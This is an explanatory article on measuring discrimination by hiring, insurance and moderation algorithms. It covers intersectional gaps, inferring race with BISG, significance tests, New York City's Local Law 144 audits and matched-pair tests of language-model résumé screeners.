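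In hiring, the position someone applied for is usually a good control. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group by US standards. Pooling the positions can hide this. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana describes a model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced. But if the employer steers women towards its worst-paid jobs, a comparison within each job will not detect it.

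### Crossing race with sex

A screener could advance 60% of Black men and white women but only 40% of Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, both races and both sexes have a selection rate of 50%, and a tester who checks race and sex separately will find no disparity. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise by accident, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for reducing bias often equalize results for single characteristics but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of them.

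Calibration has the same weakness. Hu points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that everyone belongs to many groups, so a score calibrated by race may still mean different things for older and younger Black applicants. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

Nobody can test every combination, because the groups quickly become too small. Two sexes, five racial categories and two age bands make 20 groups, and a pool of 1,000 applicants may include only a few people in some of them. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues calculated that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the gap is statistically significant. A system that treated everyone alike would reject every member of a 20-person group about 12% of the time.

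So a tester should choose the combinations in advance, pool several months of data where possible and publish the uncertainty alongside each figure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that exceeds sampling error. This prevents false alarms, but a small group can suffer a serious disparity and still score zero, so a zero for a small group is not evidence of fair treatment.

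### Matching the measure to the decision

For hiring, selection rates within each position are the best place to start, because they match the first step of a disparate-impact claim and the employer already has the data. The employer can't calculate true error rates directly because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, a problem that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. Bana suggests advancing a small random sample of the applicants the software would have rejected and tracking their performance. The employer can then estimate each group's true positive rate and see whether good workers from one group are more likely to be rejected.

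Insurance pricing should be tested for calibration, meaning that among customers with the same predicted cost, each group's actual claims should average about the same. This measure suits insurance because the law generally allows prices that follow expected costs, and insurers eventually see their customers' claims. Calibration alone is not enough. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank that scores applicants only by zip code, ignoring everything else it knows about them. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas. An insurer could overcharge careful drivers in the same way, so a tester should also check whether the model ignores information that would distinguish customers with low expected costs from those with high ones.

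In content moderation, error rates matter most because equal removal rates can hide wrongful removals. Which error to compare first depends on what happens after a post is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people. By the same reasoning, a platform that removes posts automatically should first compare false positive rates across the groups of people who wrote the posts, while one that sends flagged posts to human reviewers should first compare how often it misses abuse aimed at different groups. Unlike an employer, a platform can estimate both error rates by checking random samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up, provided its reviewers understand the slang and dialects used.

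## Finding out who belongs to which group

A tester can't calculate any of these measures without knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations don't know. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask people applying for a car loan or credit card about their race, although the law requires mortgage lenders to record it. The ban makes it harder for lenders to discriminate on purpose, but also harder to find out whether their decisions hurt one race more than another. Companies often have people's age and sex on file, so most of the research concerns race and ethnicity.

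### Asking people

The best source is usually the person concerned. An organisation can invite applicants or customers to state their race, promise to use the answers only for testing, and hide those answers from whoever makes the decisions. Researchers usually treat self-reports as correct when they judge other methods.

The main problem with asking people to report their own group is that most may not answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race in its voluntary survey. That is still a lot of people, but they chose to answer and may differ from everyone else. LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for this statistically. Their corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but not reliably its size. An employer can at least compare how often it advanced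 applicants who answered and applicants who didn't. If those rates were 40% and 25%, the self-reports would be a poor guide to the whole pool.

Delays in reporting race can also distort estimates of disparities. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), a study of health records, found that the size and direction of the error from missing reports varied by group and by health outcome. Filling the gaps with inferred race did not reliably correct it.

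### The end of EEO-1 reports

Large American employers have had a strong reason to collect data on their workers' sex, race and ethnicity. From 1966 the EEOC required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report this data each year for ten job categories on a form called the EEO-1. The forms typically covered 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the requirement, and on 8 December it voted to do so, according to NPR.

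Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argues that the forms cost employers hundreds of millions of dollars and encourage them to hire by race and sex. She adds that the agency can still subpoena the figures during an investigation. Former Democratic officials reply that there is little evidence that companies use the data for quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, pointed to an investigation of Vallarta, a California supermarket chain that the EEOC accuses of failing to recruit or hire non-Hispanic workers. Vallarta's EEO-1 data showed that nearly all its employees were Hispanic. The EEOC could have subpoenaed the same figure, but only after finding some other reason to investigate.

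Testers lose less than investigators do, because the forms counted employees, not applicants, and so never supplied selection rates or showed which group any individual belonged to. But the EEOC also published combined figures by industry and job category, which an employer could compare with its own workforce, and the latest are for 2023. Testers could lose more if employers stop asking about race because no form requires it, so an employer that wants to test its hiring software should keep asking.

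### Linking records

An organisation can sometimes find self-reported race in another organisation's records. North Carolina's public voter file, for example, lists names, addresses and race, so a company could match its customers to it. Matching leaves out people who aren't registered to vote, and two people with the same name can easily produce a false match. The file is probably more useful for checking other methods, because a tester can infer each voter's race and then see how often the inference was wrong.

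### BIFSG step by step

The usual way to infer race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. BIFSG adds the first name. Both use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(group | surname, first name, address) = P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(address | group) / the same product summed over all groups

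Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and people who share a certain person's surname are split evenly between them, so the starting probability for each group is 0.5. Now suppose 0.4% of group A lives in this person's neighbourhood, compared with 0.1% of group B, so the address is four times as likely for a member of A. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002 for A and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for B. The probability of A is 0.002/0.0025, or 0.8. If the person's first name is twice as common in group B, the odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the probability falls to 0.67.

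The formula needs the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood, which is easily confused with the share of the neighbourhood that belongs to each group. If B is four times as large as A, this neighbourhood has equal numbers of both, but living there is still evidence for A because a member of A is four times as likely to live there as a member of B.

The formula also assumes that, within a group, names and addresses are unrelated. This isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Broad racial categories make the problem worse. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, note that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. They also advise using the racial mix of the population under study, if the tester knows it, instead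 of the national mix, because a company's applicants may not resemble the national population.

Some names are too rare to appear in the census tables that link names to groups. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) used voter files from six states and had to rely on address alone for about 18% of voters. A newer variant, *ℓBISG* (2026), needs only lists of names associated with each group and performed as well as standard BISG in Florida and North Carolina. The paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon, so it may help where no such census tables exist.

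A method that is accurate overall can still make large errors for one group. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters and assigned each to the most likely group. About 81% of the labels were right. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black, but the method correctly labelled only 65% of Black voters and labelled 32% of them White.

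### Two estimates from the same probabilities

Once each person has a probability of belonging to each group, testers commonly estimate a disparity in one of two ways. The first is to assign everyone to their most likely group, so that a person with a 0.8 probability of belonging to A counts entirely as A. The second is to weight by probability, so that the same person counts as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. The weighted approval rate for a group is Σ(p × y)/Σp, where p is each person's probability of belonging to the group and y is 1 if the lender approved them and 0 if not.

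*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the two methods disagree badly. A rich neighbourhood has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and a poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points. A tester who has only addresses and assigns each person to their most likely group will label the whole rich neighbourhood A and the whole poor one B, and will report a gap of 100 points, whereas weighting gives the correct 40.

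But now imagine a lender that approves every member of A and no member of B, wherever they live. It approves 70 people in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one. Weighting spreads those approvals over both groups and almost hides the discrimination:

| | Lender decides by neighbourhood | Lender decides by group |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 points | 100 points |
| Likeliest-group estimate | 100 points | 40 points |
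| Weighted estimate | 40 points | 16 points |

Weighting works if group membership makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same name and address. It understates the gap if members of the favoured group do better than their neighbours from the other group. Chen and colleagues show that, in a large sample, the error in a group's estimated approval rate is the negative of an average covariance divided by the group's share of the population. The covariance is between membership and approval among people with the same name and address. Estimates that assign each person to their most likely group are harder to correct because several errors can push them in opposite directions.

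A deeper problem is that very different decisions can produce the same data. The second lender's totals would still be 70 and 30 approvals if it had approved all 30 members of B and 40 members of A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30 members of B in the poor one. B's approval rate would then be 20 points higher than A's. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that inferred labels generally can't determine a disparity exactly. They recommend reporting the full range of disparities that fit the data, which here runs from a 20-point gap in B's favour to a 100-point gap in A's. The range is narrower when names and addresses predict the group or the decision well.

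### How large the errors are in practice

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications that included self-reported race, inferring race from the applicant's location alone. Assigning people to their most likely group overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. When they raised the certainty required for a label from 50% to 90%, the overstatement grew, and the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%.

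In McCartan and colleagues' North Carolina data, the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but a standard BISG estimate was 24.1. Their method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5 by comparing people with different surnames in the same area. Suppose that in one area, people with one surname are 90% likely to be Black and have a loan approval rate of 44%, while people with another are 10% likely to be Black and have a rate of 76%. If surnames themselves don't affect approval, the rates must be 40% for Black residents and 80% for the rest. That assumption fails if a recruiter discriminates by name, so BIRDiE suits anonymous screening better than a process in which managers read names.

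Weighting should also work for an algorithm if the race probabilities account for every input the algorithm uses. This is rarely practical for a résumé screener with hundreds of inputs, because the census has no table of race by employment history.

In insurance, using inferred race can make a measured premium gap larger or smaller. Xin and colleagues gave each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, sex and ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. When each voter was instead labelled with their most likely group under BIFSG, this gap grew to $3.42, while the Hispanic gap shrank from $3.55 to $3.32. Mislabelling mixes the groups, which by itself would have reduced the Black gap to $1.71. But the errors also varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes, which affects premiums,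 and this more than cancelled the reduction.

### The insurers' objection

A draft Colorado rule proposed estimating every applicant's race with BIFSG. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), a law firm's note for insurers, objects that this "introduces a significant error rate into the analysis". New York's insurance regulator, in its 2024 guidance, does not expect insurers to collect more data on race and lets them test with group membership "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

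The errors are real, but they don't justify skipping the test, since they can hide discrimination as easily as exaggerate it. The objection is stronger when a regulator wants to impose a penalty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally in 2013, and Republican congressional staff later called the bureau's work "junk science". Xin and colleagues would use inferred race to diagnose problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination, which seems right. A gap that appears under both methods is a good reason to seek self-reports from a sample of customers before drawing a firm conclusion.

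### Testing without seeing the labels

A company can also arrange a test so that nobody sees a person's race next to the decision about them. For example, a trusted third party can hold the self-reports, receive the company's decisions and return only group totals. The British government has explored this idea, and Airbnb used an outside partner to compare how often hosts accepted guests of different races. Somebody still has to collect the self-reports or infer race.

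LinkedIn uses encryption to do something similar within one company. Its testing team combines BISG estimates with members' self-reports, after randomly changing some of the self-reports so that no record reveals for certain what a member answered. The product team holds the AI system's scores. Both teams encrypt their member identifiers so they can match records without revealing who is on either list. The product team then sends its encrypted scores to the testing team, which multiplies them by the race probabilities and adds up the results without decrypting them. The product team decrypts only the totals.

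This protects privacy but doesn't correct wrong labels. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) makes that criticism of Meta, which also combines BISG with privacy technology. The evaluation also questions the value of hiding BISG estimates, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate one. The case for protecting self-reports is much stronger.

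### Sensitive data in EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not among them, so employers can test for disparities by sex and age under the ordinary privacy rules. Inferring ethnicity from names is unlikely to avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

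An exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act let vendors of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover employers testing systems they had bought, or companies whose AI was not high-risk, such as car insurers. The Digital Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it, with conditions, to deployers and to other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. National Law Review reports that EU privacy authorities had urged legislators to keep the exception narrow. The final text still allows the processing only when strictly necessary.

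DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the safeguards. A vendor must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must control and document access, use protections such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also must not give other parties access, which could make it hard to use a trusted third party under this exception. A company that wants an outside tester may need another legal basis, such as people's explicit consent.

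Article 4a permits this testing but doesn't require it. Before collecting any data, a company that relies on the article should record why less sensitive data wouldn't be enough. A company testing real outcomes should usually be able to give a reason, because invented applicants can show how a model responds to a changed name but not whether real applicants from one ethnic group get fewer interviews.

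## Comparing selection rates in hiring

An employer that knows each applicant's group can test a hiring tool on real outcomes. The employer first decides whom to count, which takes more care than the short calculation that follows. It then counts how many members of each group applied and how many advanced, compares the rates, and checks whether chance could explain the gap.

### The applicant pool and the stages

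The applicant pool should contain everyone the software could have advanced or rejected for one job in a chosen period. That includes people whose applications no recruiter opened, since they may be the ones the software ranked last. The tester should remove duplicate applications and anyone who withdrew before the decision. If the vendor updates the model or the employer changes the cutoff score during the period, the tester should treat applicants from before and after the change as separate pools.

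The tester then picks a stage and decides what counts as advancing. This decision is easy when the software rejects people outright. When it only ranks them and a recruiter works down the list, the tester can reasonably count everyone the recruiter reached as having advanced.

The same calculation then applies to the next stage, counting only the people who reached it. The impact ratios multiply across stages, so a hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even when every stage passes. For example, if a group's impact ratio is 0.90 at each of three stages, its ratio for the whole process is about 0.73.

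One stage of a hiring process can also have a disparate impact that the final selection rates don't show. In Connecticut, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that the final promotion rates did not excuse the test, because the Black candidates who failed it had already lost their chance at promotion.

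### The impact ratio and the significance test

Suppose 600 members of group A and 400 members of group B apply for a job, and the software advances 180 and 92 of them. The selection rates are 30% and 23%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.23/0.30, or 0.77. That is below 0.80 and fails the four-fifths rule.

The rule was never the legal definition of discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, quote the EEOC itself calling it "merely a rule of thumb". Its main weakness is that it ignores the number of applicants. A significance test makes up for this by working out how often a gap this large would arise if the software treated both groups alike:

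z = (rate A − rate B) / √[r × (1 − r) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here r is the selection rate for everyone together, 272/1,000 or 0.272, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group. The denominator is 0.029, roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. The actual gap of 0.07 is 2.4 times as large, so z is 2.4. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone produces one that extreme only 5% of the time. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court used a similar threshold of "two or three standard deviations".

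The two tests can disagree, as these invented pools show:

| Applicants | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio | z | How often chance gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 of 600 (30%) | 92 of 400 (23%) | 0.77 | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 18,000 of 60,000 (30%) | 11,600 of 40,000 (29%) | 0.97 | 3.4 | 0.07% |

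The pool of 1,000 fails both tests. The gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance, so the employer should find its cause and determine whether it can prove business necessity.

With 100 applicants the ratio is slightly worse, but the evidence is much weaker. If one more member of group B had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.83. The data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about 25 percentage points in group A's favour to 10 in group B's. The employer can't conclude from this that the software is fair and needs data on more applicants. If the selection rates stayed the same, the gap would become statistically significant at roughly 560 applicants.

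With 100,000 applicants, the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is only one percentage point, and most employers would be right to address larger gaps first. It still matters to the people affected. At group A's rate, 400 more members of group B would have advanced, and it would be worth checking whether one job or office accounts for most of them.

An employer should report both figures even if the EEOC rescinds the Uniform Guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that class actions often depend on showing statistically significant disparities. Comparing rejection rates also helps when nearly everyone passes a stage. If 98% of group A and 90% of group B pass, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the software rejects members of group B five times as often.

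### Small numbers and Fisher's exact test

The formula for z is an approximation that becomes unreliable in small pools. The usual advice is to calculate how many people in each group would have advanced, and how many the software would have rejected, if both groups had the same selection rate. If any of those four numbers is below five, the tester should use Fisher's exact test instead.

Suppose ten members of each group apply, and the software advances six from group A and one from group B. The formula gives a z of 2.3, which would be significant, but at equal rates only 3.5 people from each group would have advanced, too few for the formula to be reliable. Fisher's test counts the possibilities directly. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven people out of 20. In 2,220 of them group B gets one place or none, and in another 2,220 group A does. A random draw would therefore give a split at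 least this uneven 5.7% of the time, slightly above the 5% standard for significance.

### Pooling jobs

Small numbers tempt testers to combine different jobs, and this can badly mislead them. Suppose an employer fills warehouse and finance jobs with the same software:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75, against B |
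| Finance | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75, against B |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.80, against A |

Group B has a lower selection rate in each job but a higher rate in the combined figures, because most of its members applied for the warehouse, where a larger share of applicants are selected. The combined gap is statistically significant, even though it is in the opposite direction from the gap in each job.

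Pooling can also create a gap where there was none, as it did with Berkeley's departments. If the software advanced 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants in each group, the combined rates would be 30% for group A and 50% for group B.

A safer method is to calculate the shortfall in each job and add them up. At the warehouse's overall rate, about 146 members of group B would have advanced, and 135 did. At the finance job's overall rate, about 19 would have advanced, and 15 did. Group B is 15 places short in total. The Mantel–Haenszel test compares this total with what chance would produce and gives a z of 2.7. The method is particularly useful for employers with many small jobs, where a gap may not be significant on its own, as in finance.

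An employer that tests 40 jobs separately at the 5 percent significance level should expect about two significant gaps from chance alone. It should retest the jobs with significant gaps on new applicants before drawing conclusions.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City requires part of this procedure by law. *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

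For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor must also state how many people of unknown sex or race the tool assessed. The calculations don't cover age or disability. The law takes its categories from the EEO-1 form, which the EEOC has voted to abolish, so the city may have to restate them.

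The city doesn't require a significance test. In its worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference in selection rates has a z-score of about 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor who did only what the rules require would publish the ratio without reporting this.

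Some tools score applicants and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. In the city's example of a "culture fit" score, the rates are 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

The median is a poor substitute for the real cutoff if the employer interviews far fewer than half its applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews about 12% of group A and 8% of group B, and the ratio falls to about 0.70.

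Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. This avoids alarming ratios based on a handful of people, but some groups may hardly ever have an impact ratio reported. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

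An auditor does not count as independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool. It also can't have an employment relationship with the vendor or the employer during the audit, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who reports unfavorable results may worry about losing business.

### How many employers complied

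In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the other companies broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

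Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were below 0.80, but employers with bad results had reason not to publish them. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups.

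Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit reports many ratios and is counted if even one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and not from comparing men with women overall.

The city did little to find employers that were breaking the law. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of DCWP, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law and few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

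The New York State Comptroller's office then published a critical report on DCWP's work in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The 32 companies had at least tried to comply, so the recheck doesn't estimate violations among employers that published nothing.

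Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised better complaint handling and more thorough reviews, with technical help from another city office. It would not commit to looking for violators without a complaint, or to fully investigating the violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified.

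Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official, took over DCWP in 2026, and the agency has more staff, more money and a new division for data-driven investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

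### How much an audit proves

The most serious criticism is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the software's score and a recruiter's rating equally may need no audit, while a competitor that uses the same software but gives the score slightly more weight needs one. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in comments to SHRM, an association for human resources staff.

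Even a published audit may reveal little about the employer that posted it. A vendor can pool data from many customers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or has never used the tool. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from that employer, or whether the employer uses a stricter cutoff than the other customers. Gerchick and colleagues found several companies whose audits of tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to repeat results from the same analysis. Pooling data across jobs can also hide or create gaps, as in the warehouse and finance example.

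Auditors may use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the audit reports did so. Some of these used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats applicants.

A more common problem is that the sex or race of some applicants is unknown, as it was in 83% of the audits. Suppose another 100 people of unknown race had applied in the 600/400 example and the software had advanced 25 of them. If those 25 all belonged to group A and the other 75 to group B, group B's impact ratio would be 0.59. If the 25 belonged to group B and the 75 to group A, group B would have the higher selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the published audits that gave the number of unknowns. If all the unknown applicants could belong to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios might be below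 0.80. On the milder assumption that they resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

Critics also object that the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it could still lose a case under Title VII. Wright and colleagues argue that this gives employers a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio can become evidence in a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

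There is a reasonable case for leaving out a pass mark. A fixed minimum ratio of 0.80 would fail the pool of 100 applicants, where chance easily explains the gap, but it would pass a stage that rejects one group five times as often as another. It could also push employers to adjust results by race. But disclosure can replace a pass mark only if employers disclose, and New York lets them avoid that too easily.

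The law has still achieved something. Before it, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, and researchers used the published audits to find most of these faults. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a central public archive and keep old versions available. Missing audits would then be easier to spot, but a regulator would still need to find out which employers use the tools.

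Anyone relying on a published audit should first check whether it used the employer's own applicants, covered the right job and applied the real cutoff, and how many people it left out. An employer that wants to know whether its own tool has a disparate impact will need to do more than the city requires, by testing each job and stage separately and adding a significance test.

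## Testing hiring models with matched applications

A matched-pair test checks whether hiring software would treat the same person differently under another name. Selection rates can reveal a gap between groups, but they don't show this. The tester writes two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, then submits both and compares the decisions. Because the applicants are fictitious, the tester chooses their apparent race and sex instead of having to collect or infer that information about real people. An employer can therefore run the test before using the tool on real applicants.

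### From field experiments to language models

Economists first used the method on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively White or Black names. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and about half as many again of those with White names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

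In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported on a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues put the gap at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

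Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to test than people. A recruiter who received the same résumé 50 times would notice, but a tester can send each copy to a model as a separate request, so that the model processes each one without the others.

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. The researchers used a fixed instruction to have the model act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary at random, to zero. The experiment yielded 24,024 usable pairs for each model.

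A tester should use many names for each group, because a name can also suggest education, income or citizenship. It also helps to choose borderline candidates. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so there were no differences in shortlisting to measure. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the engineer every time. A test that records only yes-or-no decisions on strong résumés could easily miss a bias that would affect weaker candidates.

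### McNemar's test

If the model advances both candidates in a pair or rejects both, the name made no difference to the decision, so the test uses only the pairs in which the model advances one candidate and rejects the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did this in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, advancing only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in selection rates is the difference between those counts divided by the total number of pairs, 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

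If names had no effect, each split would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from even:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is 953 and c is 443, so χ² is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

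Pairing makes a test much more sensitive. Suppose a model judges 200 invented pairs, each with one candidate from group A and one from group B. It advances both candidates in 91 pairs, only A in nine and only B in one, for a total of 100 candidates from group A and 92 from group B. The formula for comparing selection rates gives a z of 0.8, far from significant. McNemar's test, which uses only the ten pairs where the outcomes differed, gives 4.9, which is significant. With so few of these pairs, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly. Ten coin tosses come out at least as unevenly as nine to one about 2% of the time.

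A statistically significant gap may still be small. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had advanced half the White-named candidates, a 2.12-point gap would mean an impact ratio of 0.96. In the 2004 field experiment, a gap of about three points meant a ratio of about 0.67, because employers called back so few people. A tester should report both the gap and the ratio, at a selection rate close to the employer's.

### What the studies found

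In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They put names on more than 500 real résumés and selected the 10% that best matched each job. White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. Men's names did better in 52% and women's in 11%. When they compared Black men's names with White men's, the White men's names did better in every test.

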